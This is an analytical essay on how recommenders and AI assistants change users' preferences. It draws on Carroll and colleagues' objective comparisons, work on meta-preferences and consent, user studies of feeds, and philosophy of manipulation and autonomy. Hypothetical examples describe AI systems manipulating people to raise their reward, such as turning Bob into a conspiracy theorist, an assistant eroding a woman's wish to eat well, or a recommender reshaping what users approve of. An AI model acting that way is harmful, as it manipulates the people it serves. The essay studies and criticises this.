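Suppose a trusting user's response to clickbait is worth 3 and her response to ordinary news is worth 2, but news is worth only 1 once clickbait has disappointed her. A myopic recommender, which considers only the immediate response, shows her clickbait. Over ten days, ordinary news earns 20, while clickbait on the first day followed by news earns 3 + 9 = 12. A recommender that plans for all ten days therefore avoids clickbait until the last day, when there are no later responses for it to reduce. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring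 longer planning horizons.

A longer horizon makes a recommender account for the delayed downsides of influence, but it also gives the recommender time to influence users slowly and benefit from it. A company that lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait may end up with a system that builds addictive habits.

It can also be hard to tell whether a recommender is myopic. In 2016 YouTube picked each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. Suppose people watch a clip for 5 minutes and then watch other recommended videos for 40. The clip scores 45, so its score includes the effects of later recommendations even though the system chooses one video at a time. After each retraining, the predictions reflect what the updated recommender will show next. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining approaches the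 policy that long-horizon training would find. They add that real services change too much, and filter their recommendations too heavily, for this argument to apply exactly.

### Lock-in

A system that scores everything by the person's initial preferences would not influence Bob if he started in his natural state. If he started as a conspiracy theorist, it would show him conspiracy theories forever, scoring 100 at each step. If he happened to return to his natural state, the system would keep showing them and turn him back into a conspiracy theorist, because his new objections would not affect the score. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Updating the system's record of his preferences may not help, because he will ask for more conspiracy theories as long as he is a conspiracy theorist.

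Lock-in can also involve actively preventing discovery. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a player who at first enjoys only delivering finished soups. If she puts an onion in a pot, she will start to enjoy that too, and will spend time on it that is worthless by her initial preferences. A robot that scores the game by those preferences would block her from ever adding an onion, even when one would help the team.

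A recommender could have an incentive to shift a user's preferences if its reward depended on how well the things she chooses to watch match her old tastes. The design by Everitt and colleagues avoids this because it scores the posts the system shows, regardless of what she does afterwards. But if the company never updated its model of her, the system would keep recommending football to her at forty because she liked it at seventeen.

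### Derek the poet

Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he became a poet, he would hate the life and score each step of it at −10.

Suppose Derek now values each month as a poet at 10 and each month of not writing at 0. By his initial preferences, a year of poetry is worth 120, so an assistant that uses them will push him into it and keep him there. His scores during that year will add up to about −120. Using the preferences he would have had without the assistant doesn't help, because he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

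The assistant gains nothing from Derek's change of heart, which is only a side effect of making him a poet. It may therefore have no incentive to change his preferences, as *Agent Incentives* defines the term. Under Carroll and colleagues' broader definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it changes how the person's preferences develop compared with inaction, intentionally or not. The side effects in Derek's case are harmful, so it lacks the stability that Farquhar and colleagues rely on.

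Some people would say Derek should become a poet anyway, because his ambition was never about happiness. Carroll and colleagues find it undesirable to keep someone constantly unhappy for a goal he no longer holds.

### Eight objectives

The paper compares eight objectives. In the table, *r*ₜ(θ) is the value of step *t* according to cognitive state θ. The person starts in state θ₀, is in state θₜ at step *t* and ends in θₙ after *n* steps. Without the system's influence, she would be in state νₜ at step *t*. The designers may also pick a state φ whose judgement they trust. Each sum runs over all the steps, and the system maximises the sum's expected value.

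| Objective | Formula | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ *r*ₜ(θₜ) | Makes Bob a conspiracy theorist if there are at least three steps |
| Final | Σ *r*ₜ(θₙ) | Makes Bob a conspiracy theorist even if there is only one step |
| Initial | Σ *r*ₜ(θ₀) | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one, and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural-shift | Σ *r*ₜ(νₜ) | Makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained | Σ *r*ₜ(θₜ), but only with policies that leave the probabilities of all paths of cognitive states as they are under inaction | Forbids a tutor to give a pupil a love of reading |
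| Myopic | *r*ₜ(θₜ) for the current step only | Shows clickbait |
| Privileged | Σ *r*ₜ(φ) | Makes Derek a poet if φ is his ambitious state |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | Σ *r*ₜ(θ) at least as high as under inaction for every θ the person could reach, with no further gain for one θ possible unless another loses | Often allows only inaction |

The final objective is the most permissive, because it lets a system do anything to people as long as they approve afterwards. Showing Bob conspiracy theories once is worth 100 to the person he becomes, compared with 10 for leaving him as he is. The privileged objective works well if the designers choose the right state, but that choice requires the judgement that all of these designs were meant to avoid.

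Unambiguous desirability allows a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction when judged from every cognitive state the person could reach. The paper's example of helpful influence under this rule is Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An assistant may persuade Taylor to do either, because every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. The rule forbids the conspiracy theories in Bob's case because his natural self considers them worse than inaction.

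Versions of the user that will never exist can also veto a policy. If a music service could make a listener despise jazz, the version of her who despises it can veto introducing her to jazz, even if the service would never make her despise it. The more ways a recommender can change people, the fewer policies the rule allows. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule may allow only inaction, and suggest that designers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

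### How much the examples establish

Each of the eight objectives permits objectionable influence or forbids helpful influence in at least one example. An acceptable objective may still exist. The paper tests only eight, on examples with only a few states, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts on the outcomes are open to dispute. An objective that fails in Derek's example may also work well enough for a music service.

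One obvious improvement to try is combining objectives. The 2022 paper on induced shifts gave equal weight to a user's current tastes, her initial tastes and her tastes under random slates. If inaction replaces random slates, this combination protects Bob. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, each further step of conspiracy theories is worth 100 − 100 − 100 = −100, while leaving him in his natural state is worth 30 a step. But the recommender would still make Derek a poet, because each month of poetry he hates is worth −10 + 10 + 10 = 10, and leaving him alone is worth 0. A heavier weight on current preferences would protect Derek, but too heavy a weight would bring back the problem with Bob.

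Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no straightforward solution. They are cautiously optimistic, though, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which of a person's preferences count when those preferences change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), who build on this framework, argue that alignment is underdetermined until designers make assumptions about which changing preferences should count.

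Another limitation of the framework is that its reward functions score the system's actions, so users can say how their tastes should change only indirectly, by scoring particular actions. A listener cannot say directly that she would be glad to come to like jazz by hearing more of it, but not by having everything else disappear from her feed. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate the change from one cognitive state to another.

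## Can users say which changes they welcome?

Users can judge changes in their own tastes directly when asked. A recommender may cause changes that a user wanted, so Ashton and Franklin use the user's answer to decide whether a change was acceptable. They object both to penalising a recommender for changing tastes and to removing its incentive to do so, because both approaches treat changes the user wanted the same as changes the user would have refused.

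### Liking something and wanting to like it

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Ashton and Franklin distinguish four cases by whether a person likes something and whether she approves of her own liking or disliking. The exercise and film examples are theirs.

| | She likes it | She dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| She is glad of this | Righteous pleasure: she loves jazz and is happy that she does | Righteous hatred: she can't stand gambling videos and is happy about that |
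| She wishes it were otherwise | Guilty pleasure: she enjoys a film and wishes she didn't | Guilty hatred: she dislikes exercise and wishes she didn't |

Clicks can at best distinguish the columns. A guilty pleasure and one the user approves of produce the same viewing history, so a service has to ask the user which it is.

The table describes someone's attitudes at one moment, but the complaint about recommenders is about how attitudes change. Suppose a viewer hates gambling videos and is glad she does. After two months of recommended clips, she enjoys them and feels ashamed. She still disapproves of liking them, so the new taste is unwelcome. After another year the shame may wear off, and she would then belong in the same cell of the table as the happy jazz lover.

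Ashton and Franklin also consider what people want their future preferences to be. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine. A recommender that offered him only dishes he would enjoy today would never help him do that. They consider it harmful to keep someone in a taste she wants to leave, as well as to give her one she doesn't want. But people don't always want to lose their guilty pleasures. A man may be slightly embarrassed by soap operas and still be content to watch them for life. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so his embarrassment would be a poor reason to take the soap operas away.

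People also care how their tastes change. Someone who wants to enjoy opera might welcome a series of well-chosen recordings, but object if the app hid everything else until she gave in. Ashton and Franklin describe manipulation as an outside party deliberately changing someone's preferences without their permission. They don't think it has to be hidden, so on their view a company that explains exactly how its algorithm builds habits may still be manipulating its users if it doesn't ask their permission.

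### Consent before exposure

Ashton and Franklin propose that if a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences, it could ask her about the change before showing her the item. They compare this with film classification, which warns people about a film's content in advance, though not about its effect on them. They also suggest telling users what the system has concluded about their tastes. If the system infers that a user likes 1970s musicals and she disagrees, it can treat her viewing as an anomaly rather than a new taste.

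To ask a user in advance which changes she welcomes, a service must forecast how its recommendations will change her tastes, and such induced shifts are difficult to estimate. It is also hard to decide what to ask about, because a film certificate covers two hours of viewing, while a taste may develop over thousands of short clips. Someone who watches 50 clips a day sees 18,250 in a year. If together they raise her liking for crime by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, each clip contributes less than 0.00002 on average, which gives her little reason to refuse any one of them. The service would have to ask about the whole course of recommendations, for example by telling her that people with a history like hers usually watch twice as much crime after six months of this feed, and asking whether she wants that.

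### Before, during and afterwards

Suppose a student joins a video service in September, and the service asks how much time she would like to end up spending on chess videos. She says one hour a week. At half past midnight in November, while she is watching one speed-chess clip after another, the app asks whether she wants more, and she says yes. At her current rate, she would watch ten hours a week. By March she has joined a chess club, thinks about four hours a week is right, and is glad the service got her interested.

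In September she didn't know what it was like to follow a good game, so she couldn't weigh that pleasure properly. Her answer does have the advantage that the service had not yet influenced it.

She knew the clips well when she answered in November, but she was also absorbed in them. Kanwal and Tran cite research on present bias, in which people plan to wait for the better of two rewards while both are far off, then switch to the earlier one when it gets close. Asking a user mid-session whether she wants another clip may therefore measure much the same impulse as her clicks do.

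By March she knows what both lives are like, but she judges the change partly by the taste it gave her. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), a laboratory study of choices between lotteries, found that people also tended to favour their later choices. The experimenters reminded people that they had chosen differently from the same menu on two occasions, and asked which choice they preferred. About 71 per cent sided with the later choice and 25.5 per cent with the earlier one. We would expect this result if people had learned what they wanted in the meantime, but also if they judged both choices by their current preferences.

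The average of her three answers is five hours, which matches none of them. If the service follows the September answer, she may never join the club, and if it follows the November one, she will lose a lot of sleep. The March answer seems sensible for chess, but if the clips had shown slot machines, she could have given the same three answers and most people would trust the March one least. We evidently use some other standard to decide which answer to believe, and philosophers disagree about what it should be. In practice, a service could go ahead where the answers agree and slow down where they differ.

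### What people report about their viewing

Much of the evidence on unwanted use comes from surveys taken soon after a session. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week and collected surveys on 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between the time people meant to spend and the time they thought they had spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). With both in the same model, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. Regret was also higher at night and after people had been using a productivity app. Part of the link between the time gap and regret may come from relying on self-reports, because a person in a bad mood may both regret the session and exaggerate how far she overran.

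Ahmed and colleagues summarise larger studies with similar findings. In one study of 86,402 app sessions, a session's length did not predict how meaningful or problematic it felt, but it mattered whether people had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit. In another, based on more than 34,000 screenshots, people drifted from their original goal in about 60 per cent of sessions.

These studies measure whether users regret the time they spent, which is a poor guide to whether they welcome a change in their tastes. The student may regret watching chess until two in the morning before an exam and still be delighted that she likes chess. Someone whose feed has gradually drawn them into angry political videos may not regret any of the time they spent watching.

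In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 about individual tweets. They showed each person a mix of the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, and asked whether the person wanted to see tweets like each one. People rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological set. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the service with the engagement-based ranking, so extra time on political tweets is weak evidence that people want them.

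Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers. The resulting top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. They were also less hostile, but mainly because they left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The result might not hold for a full feed, because the ranking drew on so few tweets, but it suggests that people who say what they want may ask for a more one-sided feed.

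The participants were also existing users, so the algorithm may already have influenced both their answers and which accounts appeared in their chronological feeds.

For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 24 about news on social media. Of the 38 who passed the other checks, 34 showed a gap between the posts they engaged with and those they said they valued. Kim and colleagues excluded the other four because they wanted to learn how people make sense of the gap. The 20 participants in the final sample said they wanted good information but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When asked to arrange a news feed for an imagined person, they produced one with more reliable sources than a feed that maximised engagement, and found it more satisfying. Designing for someone else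 reduces the temptation to show off, but it also means that the answers concern what a person ought to read, not how the participants would like their own tastes to develop.

Platforms also run surveys, often asking whether a particular post was worth the user's time. Few users answer, and *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) notes that those who do are a selected group. Suppose half of all users are satisfied and 4 per cent of them answer, while only 1 per cent of the dissatisfied half do. Then 80 per cent of the respondents will be satisfied.

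### Whether people use feed controls

A button marked "not interested" lets users object without waiting for a survey. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) examined a month of records from 2022 for a sample of 27,000 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service. About 29 per cent gave negative feedback on at least one video. The rest may have been happy, overlooked the button, or doubted it would do anything.

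In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested whether prompts help people refine their stated preferences. Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that lets people write down what they want to see more of or avoid. While they browse, it asks whether certain videos fit their description and suggests new preferences based on their behaviour. In a ten-day study of 15 people, those with the prompts refined their preferences 11.50 times on average, compared with 0.14 times (equivalent to one refinement among seven people) for those who had to do so unprompted.

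In the feeds of people with prompts, 49.3 per cent of the videos were ones they wanted to see, compared with 20.3 per cent in the other group. Wanted videos took up 58.7 per cent of viewing time in the first group and 21.0 per cent in the second. Compass did much of this automatically, by sending YouTube simulated viewing signals that matched the stated preferences and by adding and removing videos on the page. People in the comparison group had to start the simulated signals by hand, and did so fewer than two times each on average. The experiment therefore shows that automatic help can bring a feed closer to what people ask for, but it doesn't show how much the reflection contributed, and its groups were very small.

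Even motivated people leave a lot out when they describe the feed they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 400 people wrote a description of a feed for the social network Bluesky. A chatbot then interviewed a random subset about the feed's purpose, its topics and the kinds of post that would help or spoil it. The rest got similar instructions and revised their description alone. Of those interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the feed built from the new description, 29 per cent preferred the one built from their original, and 23 per cent were neutral. Those who revised alone were split almost evenly.

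The chatbot offered examples and suggested directions, so the interview may have given people new wishes as well as uncovering ones they already had. Kanwal and Tran argue that any attempt to elicit preferences also influences them. Popowski and colleagues could test whether this happened in their interview by having the chatbot offer randomly chosen examples. If people's descriptions followed the examples they were given, the interview would be creating some of the preferences it records.

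### Requests in the user's own words

In October 2026, Meta introduced Facebook controls that accept free text. According to Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), users can add and manage topics for their main feed and for Reels, the short-video section. When users mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it. Large language models interpret the answer, and the recommendations change within the same session. Instagram has a similar feature that starts with a list of topics inferred from the user's activity. Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* reports that this feature began as a test on Reels in October 2025. On Threads, another Meta service, users can address a request to the algorithm in a post. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that the request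 lapses after three days.

These tools make it much easier to express wishes like "science, but nothing alarming". Meta presents them as a way for users to say what they want to see more or less of, not how they want their tastes to change. A listener who wants to learn to like jazz and one who already loves it might both ask for more jazz, but the beginner needs introductory tracks and a recommender that keeps suggesting jazz when she skips some.

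### When later behaviour contradicts a request

In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, the computer scientist Christoph Trattner (2026) imagines a woman whose friend is being tested for a serious illness. For two weeks the woman reads and watches everything she can find about it. The results are reassuring and she moves on, but her feed keeps showing her material about the illness. She can now ask it to stop. Trattner asks what happens if she then watches another video on the subject, perhaps because it frightens her.

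Meta says it combines what users write with everything it already understands about what they enjoy. Its announcement gives no rule for resolving conflicts between the two. Suppose, for illustration, that a user's request for fewer illness videos lowers their ranking score by 2, and each one she watches raises it by 0.1. After she has watched twenty, the increases have cancelled out her request, even though she never withdrew it.

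Trattner wants services to distinguish between showing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice. After a request to show less, the service could still adapt to users' behaviour, as long as they know that it will. A pause should last its stated time unless the user deliberately changes it, and reading one related article should not end it. Users could still find the topic through search or in the accounts they follow.

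A pause gives a user's considered decision priority over what she does in a weak moment. Because she can revise the decision and the pause expires, it is also much less likely to hold her to an old preference forever. She could still cancel the pause at one in the morning for the same reason she would have watched the video, so a service could delay cancellations until the next day.

European law gives users some control over recommenders. As Trattner explains, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommenders and the available ways to influence them, and the largest platforms must offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for protecting minors, which are voluntary, recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects. Trattner proposes testing whether an excluded topic comes back before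 the agreed date. He also warns that better controls cannot replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

Companies may be reluctant to let users' requests override their behaviour. *Bonsai* (2025) reports that when Meta tested partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. A feed that follows users' requests might reduce time spent by less, since it would still be personalised, but any reduction gives the company a reason to let requests have less effect over time.

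### Can a recommender change meta-preferences too?

A service that needs its users' approval can try to change what they approve of. The viewer who stopped being ashamed of gambling videos would now consent to more of them. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could aim for this, and say nobody knows how easy it would be. Asking users which meta-preferences they want to have doesn't help much, since their answers could change as well.

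They reply that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. Walking past a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but not her wish to be healthy. They accept that some events, such as a chronic illness, do change meta-preferences. For the general claim, however, they cite only the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's 2019 book, *Choosing for Changing Selves*.

Other evidence gives the claim some indirect support. Kanwal and Tran cite research finding that people across many cultures organise their values around a few shared dimensions, such as security and achievement, and that these values persist over time. They also cite surveys showing that values differ between generations, so the stability is relative. In the experiment on X's algorithm, people's opinions on political issues changed within weeks, but their party identification did not. In *On The Stability of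 Moral Preferences* (2024), people repeatedly faced the same choices about which patients should get priority. In one of its studies, average stability was at least 90 per cent for five of the six repeated scenarios, though it was lower for controversial scenarios than for the others.

None of this measures whether people's views about their own viewing habits stay stable while they use a recommender. Barua and colleagues think these views evolve through everyday use, and their participants revised their stated preferences more than eleven times in ten days. But many of those revisions probably made an existing wish more precise, as when someone who asked for science facts adds history, so they don't show that the views are unstable.

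Stable meta-preferences would also only slow the problem down. Suppose a recommender moves a user's taste by 0.3 in a year and her view of what her taste should be by 0.05. After six years at the same pace, that view will have moved by 0.3 too. A more serious worry is that any stability found today comes from services that gain little by changing meta-preferences. Once a recommender needs users' approval before it can show profitable content, training will reward it for whatever wins approval, and evidence from before that change may no longer apply.

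The year-long experiment proposed earlier would offer some protection if the service repeated its first-day question about which changes people would welcome. If approval of gambling videos rose among people with the recommender but not among those shown random slates, the company would have reason to distrust that approval, even if it was sincere.

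## Is there a fact about which changes of taste are legitimate?

Distrusting someone's sincere approval of a new taste makes sense only if something besides approval makes a change legitimate. A student who has learned to love chess and a viewer who has learned to love gambling clips may both be glad of the change. If one change is fine and the other isn't, something other than their approval must explain the difference, perhaps how the taste arose, what methods the service used, or how the person's life is going. Philosophers have defended each of these answers, which often conflict when applied to the same person.

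### The same numbers with a different story

In the Bob example, Bob hates being shown conspiracy theories in his natural state but wants more of them once he is a conspiracy theorist. In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues tell a different story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. While she is tired, she wants the trainer to leave her alone. Once energised, she wants it to nudge her, even when she is tired again and objects.

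Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana. Yet the two examples have the same states, actions and values, and differ only in their labels. If a program has only the numbers to go on, any rule that gets Diana to be more active will also turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if there is a single correct way to treat each person, it may not be possible to identify it from the mathematical structure. A log of what the system did and how each person responded wouldn't help either, because it would look the same for both.

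The two cases may still differ in a way the model leaves out. A bank's record of a £100 transfer doesn't show whether the money was a birthday present or a payment to a blackmailer, but there is still a fact about which it was. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their argument relies partly on such omissions. A critic could say that the model should include anything relevant to how the system should treat Bob and Diana. They reply that designers will find it very hard to include all of it, and that systems could plausibly learn the same values for two situations that call for opposite treatment. This is a good reason to doubt that engineers can find one objective for every situation, but it doesn't settle whether each situation has a right answer.

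Some of the missing facts concern what Bob and Diana believe. The theories Bob sees are presumably false, and he might lose interest if he knew that, whereas Diana is not mistaken about how exercise makes her feel. Carroll and colleagues mention that designers could score outcomes as the person would if her beliefs were correct. This would help Bob, provided someone can tell which beliefs are correct. It would not help with music, because neither a jazz fan nor a pop fan is making a factual mistake. The verdict on Diana is also open to dispute, since the nudge is paternalistic if she has good reasons for wanting to rest.

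### Approving of one's own desires

Ashton and Franklin's meta-preferences are close to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires. His standard example is an unwilling addict who takes the drug while wishing he didn't want it. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) makes agreement between a person's desires and second-order desires part of being authentic. Brown imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but she doesn't endorse wanting it and would rather be a painter.

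By this standard, a listener's love of jazz is her own if she is glad to have it. Brown argues that current recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design, because they learn mainly from behaviour, which looks the same for a guilty pleasure as for one the user approves of. Brown also cites an experiment in which 78 per cent of participants set binding limits on their screen time and kept using them into its final weeks. This is good evidence that people use their phones more than they would like, but it concerns the time they spend and not their tastes, as do the surveys on regret.

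Endorsement is a weak test when the influence has also changed what the person endorses. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and approves of how the assistant treated her. Her desires now conflict less than when she was struggling to eat well. If that were enough for authenticity, the assistant would have made her more authentic, even though her earlier self would have been horrified.

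Frankfurt accepted that a desire can be fully a person's own however she came to have it. This position is consistent, and it doesn't require us to tell contented people that their contentment isn't real. But it also means that if the assistant succeeds in changing what she wants, that success is a reason to stop objecting.

### How the taste came about

John Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), judges a desire by how it developed. Roughly, he counts a desire as a person's own if she did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her ability to reflect must also have been unimpaired, and she must not be deceiving herself. The woman with the assistant fails this test because she would have objected if she had noticed it soothing her worries away.

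The test also rejects some tastes that seem acceptable. Suppose a man starts going to the opera to impress a snobbish colleague. If he had noticed his motive, he would have been embarrassed and stayed at home. Twenty years later, he loves opera and can't remember the colleague's name. In his later book *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman asks instead whether the person would feel alienated from a trait when reflecting on how it developed. The opera lover passes this test because he can accept how his taste began and still value it. But this version relies on his present judgement, which the influence may have shaped. Christman requires that nothing distort the reflection, so somebody still has to decide what counts as distortion.

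To apply Christman's test to their own tastes, users of a recommender would also need to know why it showed them what it did. Brown notes that engineers still cannot explain the most sophisticated systems, so users often cannot apply the test.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about preferences that adapt to what is available. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster finds this suspect because the change happens without the fox realising it, unlike the deliberate efforts some people make to want what they can have. He also separates adaptation from learning by whether the preference reverses when the options change back. A fox who wants the grapes as soon as they come within reach had only adapted. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country, and learned which she prefers, won't change her mind just because the other becomes available again.

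Donald Bruckner replies in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. For example, a runner whose knee gives out may come to prefer swimming, and it would be strange to tell her she should keep longing for marathons. Bruckner distinguishes good adaptive preferences from bad ones by the person's own appraisal of them, which brings back the problems with endorsement. The fox's case also differs from a recommender user's, because the recommender controls which options the user can reach. A video service may withhold football because crime fans click more, whereas nobody profited from the runner's injury.

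### Hidden influence and indifference to reasons

Many accounts define manipulation by the method of influence rather than the resulting taste. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define it as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. This explains why people who find out afterwards feel "played", while people who are openly threatened resent the threat itself.

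On this definition, manipulation need not involve lies and can sometimes be justified. Susser and colleagues consider it plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthy food at eye level, because this relies on a bias that customers don't notice. They add that the benefit might justify it. Nutrition labels also affect these choices but are not manipulative, because they help people make an informed decision.

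The word "intentionally" makes the definition hard to apply to recommenders. A system may learn by trial and error that frightening clips keep tired people watching, without anyone at the company knowing. We could still say that the company manipulates its users once it finds out and carries on. Before then, the definition applies only if software can have intentions in the relevant sense.

*(Online) manipulation* (Klenk 2021) argues that manipulation need not be hidden. In one example, a man is competing for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. Without hiding his aim, he offers her drinks and praises drunkenness until she relapses. In another, Marianne, a moderate Republican, knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter are trying to provoke her emotionally, and believes that the algorithm favours such posts. Reading her feed still makes her more resentful of the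 left. If manipulation had to be hidden, her case would not count as manipulation.

Klenk adds that, on the hidden-influence view, a victim who sees through the influence no longer counts as manipulated, which puts some of the responsibility on her. Susser and colleagues could partly answer this by saying that the manipulator tried and failed, and that a failed attempt can still be wrong. But this answer doesn't fit Marianne, because the influence on her succeeds even though she sees it. The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, whom Ashton and Franklin follow on this point, agree with Klenk. Their view seems right, since knowing about a weakness often does little to remove it.

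Klenk proposes a different definition. A person acts manipulatively if he uses a method to try to make someone do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing so. Klenk first called this disregard carelessness, but now calls it indifference. He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "carelessness" too often suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan in great detail.

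The definition fits recommenders trained on engagement rather well. Such a system shows whatever gets clicks, and if a video also helps the viewer see why its subject deserves her interest, that is a side effect. But the definition would cover nearly all such recommenders, as well as a radio presenter who plays whatever stops people changing the station. Klenk can accept this, because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition and suspects that it is often permissible, as when parents deal with young children. He may therefore be right about what manipulation is without having shown which changes of taste are legitimate.

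### A better life, and by whose standard

Another approach is to ask whether the change leaves the person better off. The woman with the AI assistant is clearly worse off if her new diet makes her ill, whatever she now thinks of it. Most changes in taste have no such obvious consequences, so the answer depends on what it means to be better off. If it means enjoying life more, anyone whom a recommender has made easier to please is better off. If it means getting what one wants, we have to choose between the person's old wants and new ones, which is the original problem. Some philosophers hold that certain things, such as health, friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. On this view, a gambling habit that drives away someone's friends is bad for her, but the view offers little help in judging a move from jazz to pop.

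A common suggestion is to ask what the person would want under ideal conditions. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed judging things as an ideal observer who knows and perceives everything would. Carroll and colleagues doubt that real people could ever reach such a state and give a system feedback from it. If they are right, the ideal observer is not a practical source of training data, but it could still serve as an account of what makes a change good. Carroll and colleagues also question whether there is a single set of "true" preferences behind the changing ones.

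The second doubt is more serious for matters of taste. Suppose an ideally informed listener knows what it is like to love jazz and what it is like to love pop. She may find both lives equally good. A change in either direction then leaves her no worse off, so any complaint must be about how the service caused the change.

### Whether discovery is always innocent

Discovery seems the easiest change to defend, because the recommender only helps a person find out something about herself. Brown gives the example of Ellie House, a BBC journalist. Before she realised she was bisexual, Netflix had been recommending her more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify had suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". Brown argues that recommenders can aid self-understanding like this even while they frustrate second-order desires.

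The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who accept what an algorithm tells them about their own minds stop making up their minds for themselves. Brown replies that House did not simply believe the recommender. Its suggestions raised a question, and she answered it. This reply works for people who stop to think, but a recommendation can mislead them too. Brown imagines Farah, who regards herself as a progressive Muslim but sees a lot of content aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and limits contact with her conservative relatives. But the service showed her the content because of her London neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain which similarities they rely on. He also warns that giving users too much control could prevent discovery, since House would probably never have asked for a sapphic playlist.

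House found out about an attraction that she apparently already had. With tastes, it is often less clear what existed beforehand. If a listener loves the first Ethiopian jazz track she hears, we would naturally say that she was already disposed to enjoy the genre and the recommender revealed this. If she needs thirty tracks, all she had at the start was a disposition to come to like it. But people are disposed to come to like many things, including slot machines. Someone who finds out how much he enjoys gambling has made a real discovery about himself, and we might still blame the service that arranged it. Calling a change a discovery can therefore settle whether the recommender created the taste, but not whether it should have brought the taste out.

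L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why asking people in advance may not settle the matter. Nobody can know what a durian tastes like without tasting one. Some experiences, such as having a child, also change what a person cares about, so she can't properly imagine the result or assume she will judge it by her present standards. Paul suggests people can still choose such an experience because they want to discover what it will be like. Richard Pettigrew, whose work on changing selves Ashton and Franklin cite, thinks people can reasonably rely on how similar people fared. A recommender has plenty of such evidence, though people who came to love something judge it by their new taste.

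Paul's problem is much less severe for music than for parenthood, because a listener can try an album and stop. Watching thousands of short videos is an intermediate case. A viewer can stop after any one of them, but by the time the overall change in her taste is noticeable, she may no longer want to stop.

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes how people work towards values they do not yet fully grasp. A student in a music appreciation class doesn't love the music yet, so she can't give a music lover's reason for listening. She may mention the grade or the company, but she knows these are stand-ins for a better reason she hopes to understand later. Callard calls such reasons proleptic. The student's later judgement has some authority because she was trying to become someone who could make it.

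A listener who asks for help learning to like jazz is aspiring in this sense, and a recommender that helps her is acting like a good teacher. A listener whose tastes shift while she washes the dishes isn't aspiring to anything. Her new taste may still be legitimate, since people acquire most of their tastes without much effort, but she can't defend it as something she was working towards. Aspiration doesn't guarantee legitimacy either, because a recruit to a cult may also feel that there is something he doesn't yet understand, and work hard to become someone who does.

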